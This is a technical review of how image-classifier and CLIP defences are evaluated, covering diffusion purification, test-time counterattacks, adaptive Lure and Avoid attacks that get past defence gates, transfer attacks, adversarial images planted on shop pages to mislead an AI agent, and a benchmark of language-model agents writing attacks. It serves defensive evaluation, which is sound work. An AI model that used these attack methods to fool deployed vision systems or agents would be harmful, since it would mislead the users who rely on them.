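Basic TARO falls from first to last. The other three score higher, by small or large margins, under the attack that should be stronger, so neither attack finds all the adversarial images. The standard error on 128 images is 3 to 4 points, and the two Score-Opt-O figures may come from different set-ups, so only TARO's 17-point fall is clearly informative.

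Wesego and Rooshenas also changed the defence's settings from one attack to another, although a real defender has to choose one setting for all attacks. On CIFAR-10, basic TARO starts from a noise setting twice as high against BPDA as against PGD, and TARO-AA uses a different learning rate.

### Why early tests overstated robustness

Yoon, Hwang and Lee claimed 69.71% robust accuracy in 2021 for a purifier based on a related kind of generative model. Croce and colleagues reduced it to 33.7% in 2022. Wesego and Rooshenas list similar figures: 70.01% under BPDA, which made the attack far too weak, and 37.27% under PGD with EOT.

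*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that blurring and JPEG compression change an image little enough for BPDA's identity approximation to work, whereas diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images.

Computing exact gradients through every denoising step took too much memory, so evaluators used shortcuts. Some attacked a version with fewer denoising steps. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which stores almost nothing. It starts from the purified image and solves a second equation backward, recovering the intermediate images and the gradient together. The solver's small errors make this gradient approximate.

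The approximation can be very poor. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* reports that an adjoint attack left DiffPure with 91.67% accuracy on 100 images, compared with 93.33% without an attack. The adjoint attack took 23 minutes per image, five minutes longer than an attack with exact gradients.

A random purifier can also lead to different labels for the same image on different runs. In three trials on the same 60 images, with one purification per image, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3%. As with Hedge Defense, an attack that relies on a single random run can also be weaker, which makes the defence look stronger.

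Poorly controlled randomness can make a defence look weaker too. Suppose the purified image is misclassified in 5% of runs, and the evaluator checks one run after each of 100 attack steps. If the runs are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will fail. An evaluator who counts the first failure as a success for the attack would then record the image as broken.

This may explain part of a discrepancy in the results for DiffAttack, a 2023 attack designed for diffusion purifiers. The DiffAttack paper reported that the attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. The MEFA paper ran the same attack, scored each saved image over 50 fresh purifications, and measured 61.57%.

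### Gradient checkpointing

Gradient checkpointing gives the exact gradient without storing the network's internal results for the whole path. It works because each denoising step can be repeated exactly from just its starting image and random noise.

1. Run the purifier forward. After each step, save the image and the noise it used, and discard the network's internal results.
2. Classify the purified image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to it.
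3. Load the saved image and noise from just before the last step. Run that step again, this time keeping the internal results.
4. Use those results to carry the gradient back through the step, then discard them.
5. Repeat lines 3 and 4 for the step before, and continue until the gradient reaches the received image.

Fresh noise in line 3 would produce a different image, and the gradient would no longer belong to the path the purifier took.

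For a CIFAR-10 image in single precision, the saved image and noise take about 25 kilobytes per step, or 37 megabytes for 1,500 steps. The evaluator can keep them in ordinary memory, so the graphics processor never holds the internal results of more than one step. In MEFA's test on one image, the standard method, which stores every step's results, ran out of graphics memory beyond 150 steps. Checkpointing used a constant amount of graphics memory up to 1,500 steps, but took about twice as long as the standard method where both could run. Its gradients matched the standard ones to within about one part in a million.

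### Results with exact gradients

MEFA separates the attack from the scoring. The attack takes 100 steps, averages the gradient over 20 random purifications at each step, and saves an adversarial image. The scoring then purifies that image up to 50 times and averages the classifier's outputs. Because the image is saved, scoring for one purifier took 27 seconds per image instead of 13 minutes, and the evaluator can repeat the scoring with more runs without attacking again.

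Averaging over 50 runs makes the more common result even more likely. If a purified image gets the right label in 60% of single runs, a majority vote over 50 runs is right about 90% of the time. If only 40% of single runs are right, the vote is nearly always wrong. For DiffPure, going from one run to 50 raised clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33% but lowered accuracy under attack from 45.69% to 42.75%.

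The table gives results for 510 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with 50 purifications per image. The classifier alone scores 95.10% on the clean images.

| Purifier | Clean (%) | BPDA (%) | Exact gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure (continuous diffusion) | 93.33 | 86.08 | 42.75 |
| Discrete diffusion | 92.94 | 76.47 | 35.29 |
| Energy-based | 85.69 | 49.80 | 6.08 |

Nie and colleagues had reported 70.64% accuracy for DiffPure. On ImageNet at 4/255, they reported 40.93% with one classifier and 44.39% with another, while attacks using exact gradients left 22% and 34% on a sample of 100 images. The sample is small, but accuracy under exact gradients was lower than reported in all three comparisons.

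An energy-based model gives each image a single number, its energy U(x), which is lower for more likely images. The purifier takes 1,500 steps of the form

x_{k+1} = x_k − (η²/2) ∇U(x_k) + ηz_k

where z_k is fresh random noise and η sets the step size. Each step follows the raw gradient, so BPDA leaves out the second derivatives of U.

The 6.08% figure comes from a retrained model. The original energy network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the exact gradient is the same as BPDA's. The MEFA researchers trained a replacement with smooth activation functions, whose second derivatives are useful to an attacker. The original kept 53.5% accuracy in their test, close to the 54.90% its designers had reported. It may have just as many adversarial images as the smooth version, which also looked fairly robust under BPDA, but these tests don't prove it.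 A simple check would be to test the original on adversarial images made against the smooth version.

How well a purifier works also depends on its generative model's training data. With discrete diffusion, accuracy under PGD with exact gradients was 35.48% when the model was trained on CIFAR-10 and 37.89% when it was trained on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet photographs. It was only 7.65% when the model was trained on pictures of food.

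### Perturbations that a denoiser leaves alone

An attacker can also choose changes that denoisers tend to preserve. DiffBreak (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) includes an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them by a measure of perceived similarity instead of a per-pixel budget. Natural images are full of gradual changes in brightness and colour, so a denoiser is unlikely to remove a few more. In tests by Wesego and Rooshenas, this attack reduced accuracy with a DiffPure-style purifier to 0.0%.

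Under the same kind of attack, TARO-AA kept 90.10% accuracy and AAOpt kept 85.41%. TARO-AA's clean accuracy is about 92%, so the attack hardly worked on it. The result can't be compared directly with the 8/255 figures because each trial used only 64 images and the attack had no per-pixel limit.

A purifier can restore the right answer while leaving most of the perturbation in place. In the shop-page test, low-frequency perturbations typically kept 91% of their energy after a four-step purifier called DC-4, but the agent chose correctly on 87.5% of the attacked pages.

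### Attacks that transfer from one purifier to another

Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to know which purifier a system uses. They used plain PGD with EOT to attack a simple diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then submitted the resulting images to eight other purifiers. All the systems used the same ordinary ImageNet classifier, whose weights the attacker had. The attack budget was 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and the test used 500 images.

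| Purifier | Errors on clean images (%) | PGD on the classifier alone (%) | Transfer from the three-step purifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 94.2 |
| JPEG compression | 10.6 | 19.4 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 63.6 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 58.0 |
| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 91.2 |

The figures are error rates, so a higher figure means a more successful attack. Wang and colleagues report an average of 80.4%, which includes the classifier with no purifier. The average across the eight purifiers alone is about 79.5%.

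DiffPure looks almost immune to adversarial images made using only the classifier, which raise its error rate by only about one percentage point. But when the same PGD method is run through a different purifier that needs much less compute, the resulting images make DiffPure fail nearly two thirds of the time. Each attack took 2.3 minutes per image and needed no gradients from DiffPure.

The attack depends heavily on the choice of substitute, since images made through the averaging filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. A weak purifier lets through many changes that a stronger one removes, so an attacker needs a substitute that removes most of them. Keeping the choice of purifier secret therefore gives little protection if the attacker has the classifier's weights and a reasonable diffusion model. These results don't cover attackers without the weights.

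### Purifying what an AI agent sees

Diffusion purifiers usually work at a fixed size, often 256 by 256 pixels. Shrinking an image to that size can destroy small text, which an agent needs when it reads web pages or signs in photographs. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tested this on questions about text in photographs. Resizing the image for the four-step purifier lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points. The same purifier lowered it by 4.0 points when it worked on overlapping tiles at the original size and took a vote over 20 runs.

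The study then attacked the agent on the shop pages through each defence. DC-4+ is the same four-step purifier with more noise added to most of the page.

| Defence | Clean cost (points) | Attacker unaware of the defence (%) | Adaptive attacker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Fixed noise level of 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC-4+ | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

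The extra noise in DC-4+ adds 23 points against the adaptive attacker but seems to add less than two against the unaware one, so tuning the noise level against the unaware attacker would again be misleading. All the figures for the adaptive attacker are upper bounds, and a longer attack lowered two of them.

The purifiers still resist the attack much better than JPEG compression does, even though the attacker can change pixels by up to 64 levels. But the attacker controls only one product photo, and the agent chooses among five products, so these percentages are weak evidence of how well a purifier would work when an attacker can alter the whole image.

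### Comparison with adversarially trained models

A fair comparison would use the same architecture, test images and attack strength for both kinds of defence. Wesego and Rooshenas come closest by listing CIFAR-10 results under PGD at 8/255, grouped by classifier size, but they don't report rerunning the adversarially trained models. The table shows the most robust adversarially trained model at each size, next to DiffPure with an ordinary classifier.

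| Classifier | Adversarially trained, clean (%) | Adversarially trained, PGD (%) | DiffPure, clean (%) | DiffPure, PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.51 | 66.01 | 91.41 | 51.25 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 92.97 | 72.46 | 92.15 | 57.03 |

The adversarially trained model is about 15 points more robust at both sizes. DiffPure has better clean accuracy with the smaller network, but this advantage disappears with the larger one. Using MEFA's 42.75%, which also comes from a WideResNet-28-10, would widen the gap, although AutoAttack would probably lower the adversarially trained model's robust accuracy by a few points as well. DiffPure needs 100 denoising steps for each purification, or 5,000 for the 50 runs behind that figure, while a static model needs one forward pass.

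TARO-AA is the exception, scoring 87.50% under AutoAttack. That is almost 14 points above the top entry on RobustBench, and the sample of 128 images is large enough to rule out chance as the main explanation. But the score comes from its designers' own attack, and their results for Score-Opt-O suggest that this attack misses many adversarial images. Two tests that need little compute would make the figure more informative. An evaluator could report the worst case over the PGD and AutoAttack images, and test TARO-AA on images made through the three-step purifier that defeated DiffPure.

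## Counter-perturbing images for vision-language models

Purification needs a separate generative model, but several recent defences for CLIP need only CLIP. They shift CLIP's representation of the input image, usually without choosing a class to move it toward.

### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder f turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder does the same for a sentence. CLIP's designers trained both on 400 million images with captions, so that an image and its caption get embeddings that point in similar directions. To classify a photograph, the user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP compares the image's embedding with each sentence's embedding t_i using cosine similarity:

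p_i = exp(cos(f(x), t_i)/T) / Σ_j exp(cos(f(x), t_j)/T)

The constant T is usually 0.01, so small differences in similarity have a large effect on the probabilities. If an image has a similarity of 0.28 to "cat" and 0.25 to "dog", CLIP gives "cat" a probability of 95%.

The user can change the list of classes without training anything, but fine-tuning tends to damage this flexibility. Xing and colleagues tested CLIP on 16 data sets, including photographs of pets, satellite images and textures. Its average accuracy was 61.51% on clean images and 2.70% under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of only 1/255. Three versions that they fine-tuned on adversarial images scored between 20.00% and 28.76% under attack, but only between 40.25% and 51.02% on clean images. A defence that leaves the weights unchanged could avoid the extra training and much of this drop in clean accuracy.

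### Pushing the embedding away from where it started

Xing and colleagues' main proposal is Test-Time Counterattack (TTC). It relies on an effect they call false stability, in which weak random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one. TTC uses this difference as a gate, a test for whether to counter-perturb the image.

1. Add random noise n of up to ε_d to each pixel of the incoming image x', and measure the relative drift of its embedding, τ = ‖f(x' + n) − f(x')‖ / ‖f(x')‖.
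2. If τ is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy copy.
3. Otherwise, start from the noise and take N gradient steps that increase ‖f(x' + r) − f(x')‖, projecting the nudge r onto the defence budget each time.
4. Average the starting noise and the nudges from all the steps, giving later ones more weight, and classify the result.

With N at 2, the final nudge has 87% of the weight.

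Unlike the anti-adversary layer for CLIP, TTC does not use the text, so it has no pseudo-label to reinforce. However, its objective only measures how far the image's embedding moves from its original position, not in which direction. A small nudge r moves the embedding by approximately Jr, where J is the encoder's matrix of derivatives, so r and −r move it about equally far in opposite directions and score about the same. If one leads toward "cat" and the other toward "dog", the result depends on the random start.

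TTC can do better than chance only if the attacked image is in an unusual position on the loss surface. PGD probably leaves the image near a local maximum, where most large moves lower the loss. Large moves are more likely to raise the loss of a correctly classified clean image, because it is more likely to start near a minimum.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, ran TTC with the gate switched off, using a larger CLIP model and eight data sets. Accuracy was 70.9% on images from a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255 but only 21.3% on clean images, which the model alone classifies with 76.1% accuracy. TTC borrows its objective from a label-free attack on CLIP, and it still works as an attack on clean images. Without the gate, an attacker would do far better to submit the clean image unchanged, so the defence depends on the gate.

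Xing and colleagues raised average robust accuracy from 2.70% to 39.17% against the 1/255 attack, with the gate on, a defence budget of 4/255 and two steps. Clean accuracy fell to 59.75%. Against an attack budget of 4/255 they used five steps, which raised robust accuracy from 0.09% to 20.63% and lowered clean accuracy to 55.99%. The attacker had CLIP's weights but didn't know about the defence. Xing and colleagues chose the number of steps to suit the attack budget, which a defender normally wouldn't know. They recommend at most three steps when the budget is unknown.

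The gate's reliability varies between data sets. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 81.18% with the two-step version, the same as with random noise alone, so the counterattack probably ran on very few clean images. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 59.34% with noise alone and 49.39% with TTC.

TTC also helps less when the model is already robust. At 1/255, it added 2 to 3 points on two of the three fine-tuned models, but almost 14 on the third, FARE, which was trained without labels.

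### Changing the strength, the direction and the gate

*FPT-Noise* replaces the gate with a nudge whose strength depends on the image. It measures the embedding's drift under noise of 4/255 and of 32/255, and subtracts the first from the second. The difference is usually larger for attacked images, because strong noise dislodges them. Here τ is this difference relative to the embedding's length. The defence applies the full nudge if τ exceeds 0.32 or if the nudge lengthens the embedding by more than 12.5%. Otherwise it multiplies the nudge by exp(10(τ − 0.32)), so an image with τ = 0.12 gets about 14% of it. Finally, the defence combines predictions over flipped and cropped copies.

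On the same 16 data sets at 1/255, robust accuracy was 55.11% under PGD and 56.86% under AutoAttack, with clean accuracy of about 60.5%. The attacker again didn't know about the defence, and the published equations don't limit the size of the final nudge. The ablation has no version without the flips and crops, so some of the gain over TTC may come from them. On their own, they raised robust accuracy to 33.28% in Xing and colleagues' PGD test.

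It does include a version with TTC's gate, but that version's accuracy fell to 10.38% under AutoAttack, and TTC's was only 6.89%. The weak-noise gate evidently misses many AutoAttack images, so false stability depends on how the attacker made the image. Some of the paper's other comparisons are unreliable. In the AutoAttack results, the figures for Hedge Defense are identical to those for undefended CLIP on all 16 data sets, for both clean and attacked images.

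*Diversifying Counterattacks* keeps TTC's objective but varies its direction. At each step, the defence computes the normalised gradient g, draws a random direction and removes the part parallel to g, which leaves a unit vector r⊥. It then combines them with the previous direction:

m_t = μ m_{t−1} + (1 − μ)(g + λ r⊥)

Each step changes the nudge by α · sign(m_t), where μ controls how much of the previous direction carries over and λ sets the amount of randomness. In an image with many thousands of pixel values, almost any random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so including r⊥ amounts to adding noise before taking the sign. Ignoring momentum, if the entries of g and r⊥ are both roughly normally distributed and λ is 1, the noise reverses the step for about a quarter of the pixels.

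With both budgets at 4/255 and four steps, average robust accuracy under PGD was 31.02%, against 21.22% for TTC, and clean accuracy was 58.26%, against 55.63%. In the ablation, nearly all of the robustness gain came from the new direction. The clean gain came from a softer gate, which averages several noisy copies and scales the nudge instead of switching it on or off. The main tests did not include an adaptive attack.

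Malik and colleagues change only the gate. They found that false stability reverses once the noise passes a certain level, and attacked images then drift much further than clean ones. The two-level measure in *FPT-Noise* already exploits this, but Malik and colleagues show the reversal across noise types, rotations, colour changes and several attacks. Their gate adds uniform noise of up to 24/255 and runs the defence only if the embedding drifts by more than 0.85. Otherwise, CLIP classifies the image without the added noise.

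Putting TTC behind this gate raised clean accuracy on the eight data sets from 61.7% to 73.2% at a defence budget of 4/255. Accuracy on attacked images stayed almost the same, at 69.6%. The gate left about 90% of clean images alone. Malik and colleagues chose its settings on those eight data sets, but the gate also improved results on ImageNet and four of its variants.

They computed the attacks on CLIP alone and argue that this is appropriate because the gate uses noise only for detection. That doesn't follow, since an attacker can target a detector too. The attacks are also fragile. In their control, random noise of up to 48/255, with no gate and no gradient steps, raised accuracy on attacked images from 0.01% to 60.5% and lowered accuracy on clean images by about 11 points. In two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, the difference in drift largely disappeared, so the gate is no use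 for those models.

### Correcting the embedding instead of the image

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, change the image's embedding rather than its pixels. They make five altered copies of the image, one flipped and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees either way. Rotating an attacked image weakens the attack, so the copies' embeddings should all shift from the original's in roughly the same direction, toward the true class. For a clean image, the shifts should be scattered.

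Let d_i be the shift from the original embedding to that of copy i, and d̄ the average shift. ATAC computes the agreement

τ = (1/5) Σ_i cos(d_i, d̄)

and, if this exceeds 0.85, replaces f(x') with f(x') + 7d̄. (The paper's equations and pseudocode define d_i with the opposite sign, which would move the embedding away from the copies. The sign here is the one its explanation requires.) The choice of copies matters a great deal. In an ablation on five data sets, replacing the flip and rotations with colour changes cut robust accuracy from 76.63% to 2.74%.

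Across 13 data sets, CLIP alone scored 62.57% on clean images and 0.11% under PGD with an attack budget of 4/255. ATAC scored 60.20% on clean images and 80.94% under attack. On Country211, where the model has to guess the country where a photograph was taken, undefended CLIP scored 15.25%, and ATAC scored 65.55% on attacked photographs.

These figures can't be true robust accuracies, because they are higher than the defended model's accuracy on clean images. An attacker can always submit the clean image, so a defence's robust accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy.

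Su and Balogh explain that an attacker must know the true class to raise its loss, so the perturbation points away from that class. ATAC estimates this direction and reverses it. Suppose CLIP misclassifies a clean image of a cat, with a margin of −0.5 for "cat" over "dog". The attack lowers the margin to −4, and rotated copies of the attacked image average −2. ATAC scales this average shift of +2 up to +14, which raises the margin to +10. It has used the attacker's knowledge of the true class to correct an error that CLIP made before the attack.

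They tested this on six data sets by changing how much the attack reveals about the true class.

| Attack | Undefended CLIP (%) | ATAC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 4/255 | 0.03 | 81.36 |
| PGD, 127.5/255 | 0.00 | 88.74 |
| PGD stopped at the first misclassification | 0.03 | 54.13 |
| Label-free attack on the embedding | 10.04 | 37.51 |
| PGD toward a chosen wrong class | 0.21 | 35.44 |

Raising the attack budget to half the pixel range increased the defended model's accuracy, but targeting a specific wrong class reduced it by 46 points.

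The AutoAttack results fit the same explanation. AutoAttack skips images that CLIP already misclassifies, so it adds no information about their true class. On the same six data sets at 4/255, ATAC scored 60.23% under AutoAttack, just below undefended CLIP's clean accuracy of 60.76%. ATAC restored the correct classification for nearly all the images that AutoAttack had changed, but could no longer correct CLIP's original mistakes.

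### Attacks that include the gate

The table lists the main results, all from PGD attacks that don't adapt to the defence. The last row uses a larger CLIP model, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Defence | Data sets | ε_a | ε_d | Clean, CLIP → defended (%) | Attacked, CLIP → defended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16 | 1/255 | 4/255 | 61.51 → 59.75 | 2.70 → 39.17 |
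| TTC | 16 | 4/255 | 4/255 | 61.51 → 55.99 | 0.09 → 20.63 |
| FPT-Noise | 16 | 1/255 | Not stated | 61.51 → 60.39 | 2.70 → 55.11 |
| Orthogonal counterattack | 16 | 4/255 | 4/255 | 61.51 → 58.26 | 0.06 → 31.02 |
| ATAC | 13 | 4/255 | None (changes the embedding) | 62.57 → 60.20 | 0.11 → 80.94 |
| TTC with high-noise gate | 8 | 4/255 | 4/255 | 76.1 → 73.2 | 0.01 → 69.6 |

Su and Balogh also designed adaptive attacks on ATAC and TTC. A gate gives the attacker two options. A Lure attack uses an image that opens the gate but is still misclassified after the correction. An Avoid attack uses a misleading image that keeps the gate closed, so the model classifies it uncorrected. Each attack maximises the sum of two terms.

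| Target | Attack | Classification loss measured on | Gate term |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | Lure | The corrected embedding | Raise the agreement between shifts |
| ATAC | Avoid | The original embedding | Lower the agreement |
| TTC | Lure | The counterattacked image | Lower the drift under weak noise |
| TTC | Avoid | The image before the counterattack | Raise the drift |

A gate that is either open or closed gives no useful gradient, so the attacks replace it with a smooth function. For ATAC, this function is

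g = 1 / (1 + exp(−40(τ − 0.85)))

and the simulated correction is 7g·d̄. At an agreement of 0.80 the attack applies 12% of the correction, and at 0.90 it applies 88%, so the gradient shows how to move the image across the threshold. For TTC, the pseudocode simulates one counterattack step and averages the drift over 40 noise draws, a use of EOT. All the attacks take ten steps of 1/255 within a budget of 4/255.

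| Data set | TTC, PGD (%) | TTC, Lure (%) | TTC, Avoid (%) | ATAC, PGD (%) | ATAC, Lure (%) | ATAC, Avoid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 9.06 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 86.27 | 5.83 | 11.25 |
| Caltech256 (objects) | 27.25 | 4.58 | 8.75 | 90.86 | 15.83 | 47.50 |
| OxfordPets | 24.64 | 0.00 | 1.67 | 87.46 | 10.83 | 45.83 |
| StanfordCars | 12.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 70.80 | 4.17 | 18.33 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 13.57 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 66.57 | 6.25 | 9.17 |
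| DTD (textures) | 11.40 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 76.06 | 3.33 | 15.42 |
| Average | 16.46 | 1.11 | 2.43 | 79.67 | 7.71 | 24.58 |

(The averages here come from the rows. The ones printed in the paper differ slightly.)

The Lure attack removed nearly all of TTC's robustness and about 90% of ATAC's. The Avoid attack was weaker. Su and Balogh suggest that its two aims conflict for ATAC because raising the loss on the true class makes the shifts agree more, which opens the gate.

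The adaptive test seems to have used only 240 images per data set, since every result is a multiple of 1/240. TTC's listed defence budget is 2/255 instead of the 4/255 in the PGD test, so part of its fall may come from the weaker defence. Su and Balogh were also comparing their own method with a competitor. Their attack on ATAC ran for only ten steps, which is short for a complicated defence, and they don't report a longer run or the worst case over both attacks. They count the attack's running time in ATAC's favour, but it was only about 0.65 seconds per image.

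ATAC still compares reasonably well with fine-tuning on these figures. PMG-AFT, the most robust fine-tuned model in the comparison, averages 7.59% accuracy under PGD on the same six data sets, about the same as ATAC under Lure. ATAC's clean accuracy on these data sets is 57%, against 34% for PMG-AFT. A longer attack on ATAC would show whether its remaining robustness is real.

### An old weakness and a new one

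TTC's gains, like those of Hedge Defense, came from testing against an attack that did not account for the defence and that almost any large disturbance could undo. The gains are larger on CLIP because the undefended model is so fragile. Some of ATAC's apparent robustness also comes from recovering the true label from the attack itself. Ordinary PGD images do reveal that label, but an attacker can remove much of this information by choosing a target class. CLIPure, another CLIP defence, scored zero when Wesego and Rooshenas re-evaluated it in 2026.

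The high-noise gate is harder to judge. To keep it closed, an attacker needs a misclassified image whose embedding barely changes under noise six times as large as the attack budget. This is probably harder than getting past TTC's original gate, because the noisy copies usually have to be misclassified too.

The attacker can also open the gate on purpose. When Malik and colleagues tested the counterattack without a gate, it cut clean accuracy from 76.1% to 21.3%, so at least 54.8% of all the images went from being classified correctly to incorrectly. The attacker doesn't have to fool CLIP on those images. They would only need to raise the drift above 0.85 while leaving the image just as vulnerable to the counterattack, and the defence would then cause the misclassification.

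## Checking a claimed gain and deciding whether to use the defence

Most of the defences described so far, including the high-noise gate for CLIP, did well against attacks that did not account for them. Someone deciding whether to use one first has to establish that the gain is real. Even a real gain may not be worth the running time if a plain classifier could match it with the same computation.

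### A test procedure and what each result means

Croce and colleagues recommend ways to test defences that optimise at test time. In their study, the most effective attack varied by defence, so a tester has to run several. The tests below start with the less demanding ones because if a defence fails early, the later tests may be unnecessary.

1. Attack the static model, using the same images and attack budget as for the defence. This gives the figure the defence has to beat, and a weak attack makes the comparison useless. Qian and colleagues reported 65.40% for their static model under a 100-step C&W attack, but Croce and colleagues reduced it to 7.7%.
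2. Submit high-loss images made on the static model, including those that failed to fool it, which AutoAttack leaves out. If the defended model does no better than the static one, the claimed gain has gone and the testing can stop. If it does better, the nudge corrects some of these images, but an attacker who knows about the nudge may find others.
3. Attack both models with RayS, which sees only labels, and with Square Attack, which sees scores. If RayS finds many more adversarial images than Square Attack on the defended model but not on the static one, the defence is probably distorting the scores. If the defence is random, high accuracy under RayS means little.
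4. Run a gradient attack through the whole defence, with several losses and restarts. If this does worse than the transferred images, the attack is faulty, and the tester should try another backward pass, such as the identity or an average over the intermediate images. If accuracy is still falling when the attack ends, it needs more steps.
5. If the defence is random, average the gradients over many runs, then repeat the attack with a fixed seed. If accuracy is much lower with the fixed seed, much of the apparent robustness came from the randomness.
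6. For each image, record whether any of the attacks broke it. Do the same for the static model and compare the two counts.

A defence that comes with its own training needs a second baseline, an adversarially trained network of the same size. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

If the gradient attack in line 4 keeps failing, a more complicated attack is usually the wrong response. Tramèr and colleagues' successful attacks were all simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. They often found that a complex defence depended on only one or two of its components, and attacked those. They also changed the goal of the attack. For example, an attacker can alter the cat image until a layer inside the network produces nearly the same features for it as for an ordinary photograph of a dog.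 This is especially useful against defences that try to detect adversarial images.

### The worst case, image by image

Suppose a tester runs three attacks on ten images that the defended model classifies correctly.

| Attack | Images broken | Images still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred images | 1, 2, 3 | 7 |
| Label-only | 3, 4, 5 | 7 |
| Gradients through the defence | 1, 5, 6 | 7 |
| Any of the three | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |

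Each of the three attacks alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, so their average is also 70%. But an attacker can try all three on each image and submit whichever result works, so the robust accuracy is at most 40%.

The static model needs the same worst-case count. Suppose each of the three attacks breaks the same five images on the static model, leaving five correct. The defence then gets two more images right than the static model under each attack, but one fewer in the worst case.

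Croce and colleagues' test of SODEF on a large network shows the effect on a real defence. The static model had a robust accuracy of 66.56%, and SODEF's designers claimed 71.28% with the defence. High-loss images transferred from the static model reduced SODEF's robust accuracy to 65.02%. Also counting the images that AutoAttack broke lowered it to 64.20%.

If the defence is random, the tester should score each saved image over repeated fresh runs before taking the worst case. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation practice by a single independent researcher, suggests at least 50 random draws for diffusion purifiers.

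### Sampling error

If the measured accuracy on n images is p, its standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

An accuracy of 66% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. If the tester measures the static and defended models on separate sets of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference is about 2.1 points, so a one-point gain is very weak evidence that the defence helps.

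Using the same images for both models allows a paired comparison, which can be much more precise. Only the images on which the two models differ now matter. Let b be the number that only the defended model gets right under attack, and c the number that only the static model gets right. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

| Only defended model correct (b) | Only static model correct (c) | Gain (points) | Standard error (points) |
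|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.37 |
| 60 | 50 | 1.0 | 1.05 |

With 1,000 images, both rows show a gain of one point. If the defence had no real effect, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen about 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 60 to 50 about 39% of the time. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two accuracies.

The ± figures in some papers measure variation between repeated evaluations rather than sampling error. Croce and colleagues report 33.7% ± 0.54 for Yoon, Hwang and Lee's purifier, where 0.54 is the standard deviation over five evaluations of the same attacked images. The sampling error from using only 1,000 images is almost three times as large.

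None of these calculations accounts for adversarial images that the attack missed. The anti-adversary layer's apparent 19-point gain was far larger than any sampling error.

### Warning signs in published results

Some patterns in a results table suggest that the attacks were too weak, even before anyone reruns them.

A label-only attack should not beat a gradient attack, as RayS did on the anti-adversary layer.

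A single-step attack should not be more effective than a multi-step one, but Croce and colleagues noticed that it often was in Shi and colleagues' results for SOAP.

Knowing about the defence should also help the attacker, but in the original papers on the reverse attack and AID-purifier, the adaptive attacks were weaker than the attacks that ignored the defence. Similarly, in Qian and colleagues' results, images made on the defence's own static model transferred less well than images made on a different, adversarially trained network. Croce and colleagues took this as a sign that the static model had obfuscated gradients.

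A gain that grows with the defence's step size is suspicious if the nudge hardly ever changes a label. The anti-adversary layer showed this pattern too.

A results table without these signs can still be wrong. Wu and colleagues checked Hedge Defense for several of these signs and found none. Automatic screening can also miss problems. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations a screening tool flagged for misleading gradients did have them, but this figure doesn't measure how many affected configurations the tool missed.

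### Letting an AI agent write the attack

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which is one reason so many evaluations leave them out. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write them instead. It uses 51 working implementations of published defences, including the anti-adversary layer, Hedge Defense and SOAP. An AI agent gets the code for each one and has to return 1,000 attacked images within the budget. The agent first gets the defence to run on an image, then makes it differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and finally extends that to a multi-step attack.

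*AutoAdvExBench* counts a defence as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half its clean accuracy. In the first version of the study, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences to run, made 22 differentiable and broke 11. In the later conference version, the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 30%, and the strongest combination of agents broke 37%. That combination also broke 87% of a separate set of 24 defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises, so untidy research code seems to cause much of the difficulty.

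The results for individual nudges are more informative than the totals. The table compares the lowest accuracy from any agent in the first version with Croce and colleagues' results. The models and test images may differ, so only large differences mean much.

| Defence | Clean (%) | Best agent attack (%) | Expert attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP | 86.5 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Hedge Defense | 89.8 | 66.7 | 61.0 |
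| Anti-adversary layer, first implementation | 84.9 | 65.3 | 63.7 |
| Anti-adversary layer, second implementation | 88.5 | 83.7 | 63.7 |

One agent came close to the expert result on SOAP. The benchmark includes two implementations of the anti-adversary layer. One agent lowered the first's accuracy by almost 20 points, but no agent lowered the second's by more than 5, even though an attacker only has to run PGD on the static model and submit the resulting images. The failure on the second fits Carlini and colleagues' observation that the best model never found a way round a defence's obfuscated gradients.

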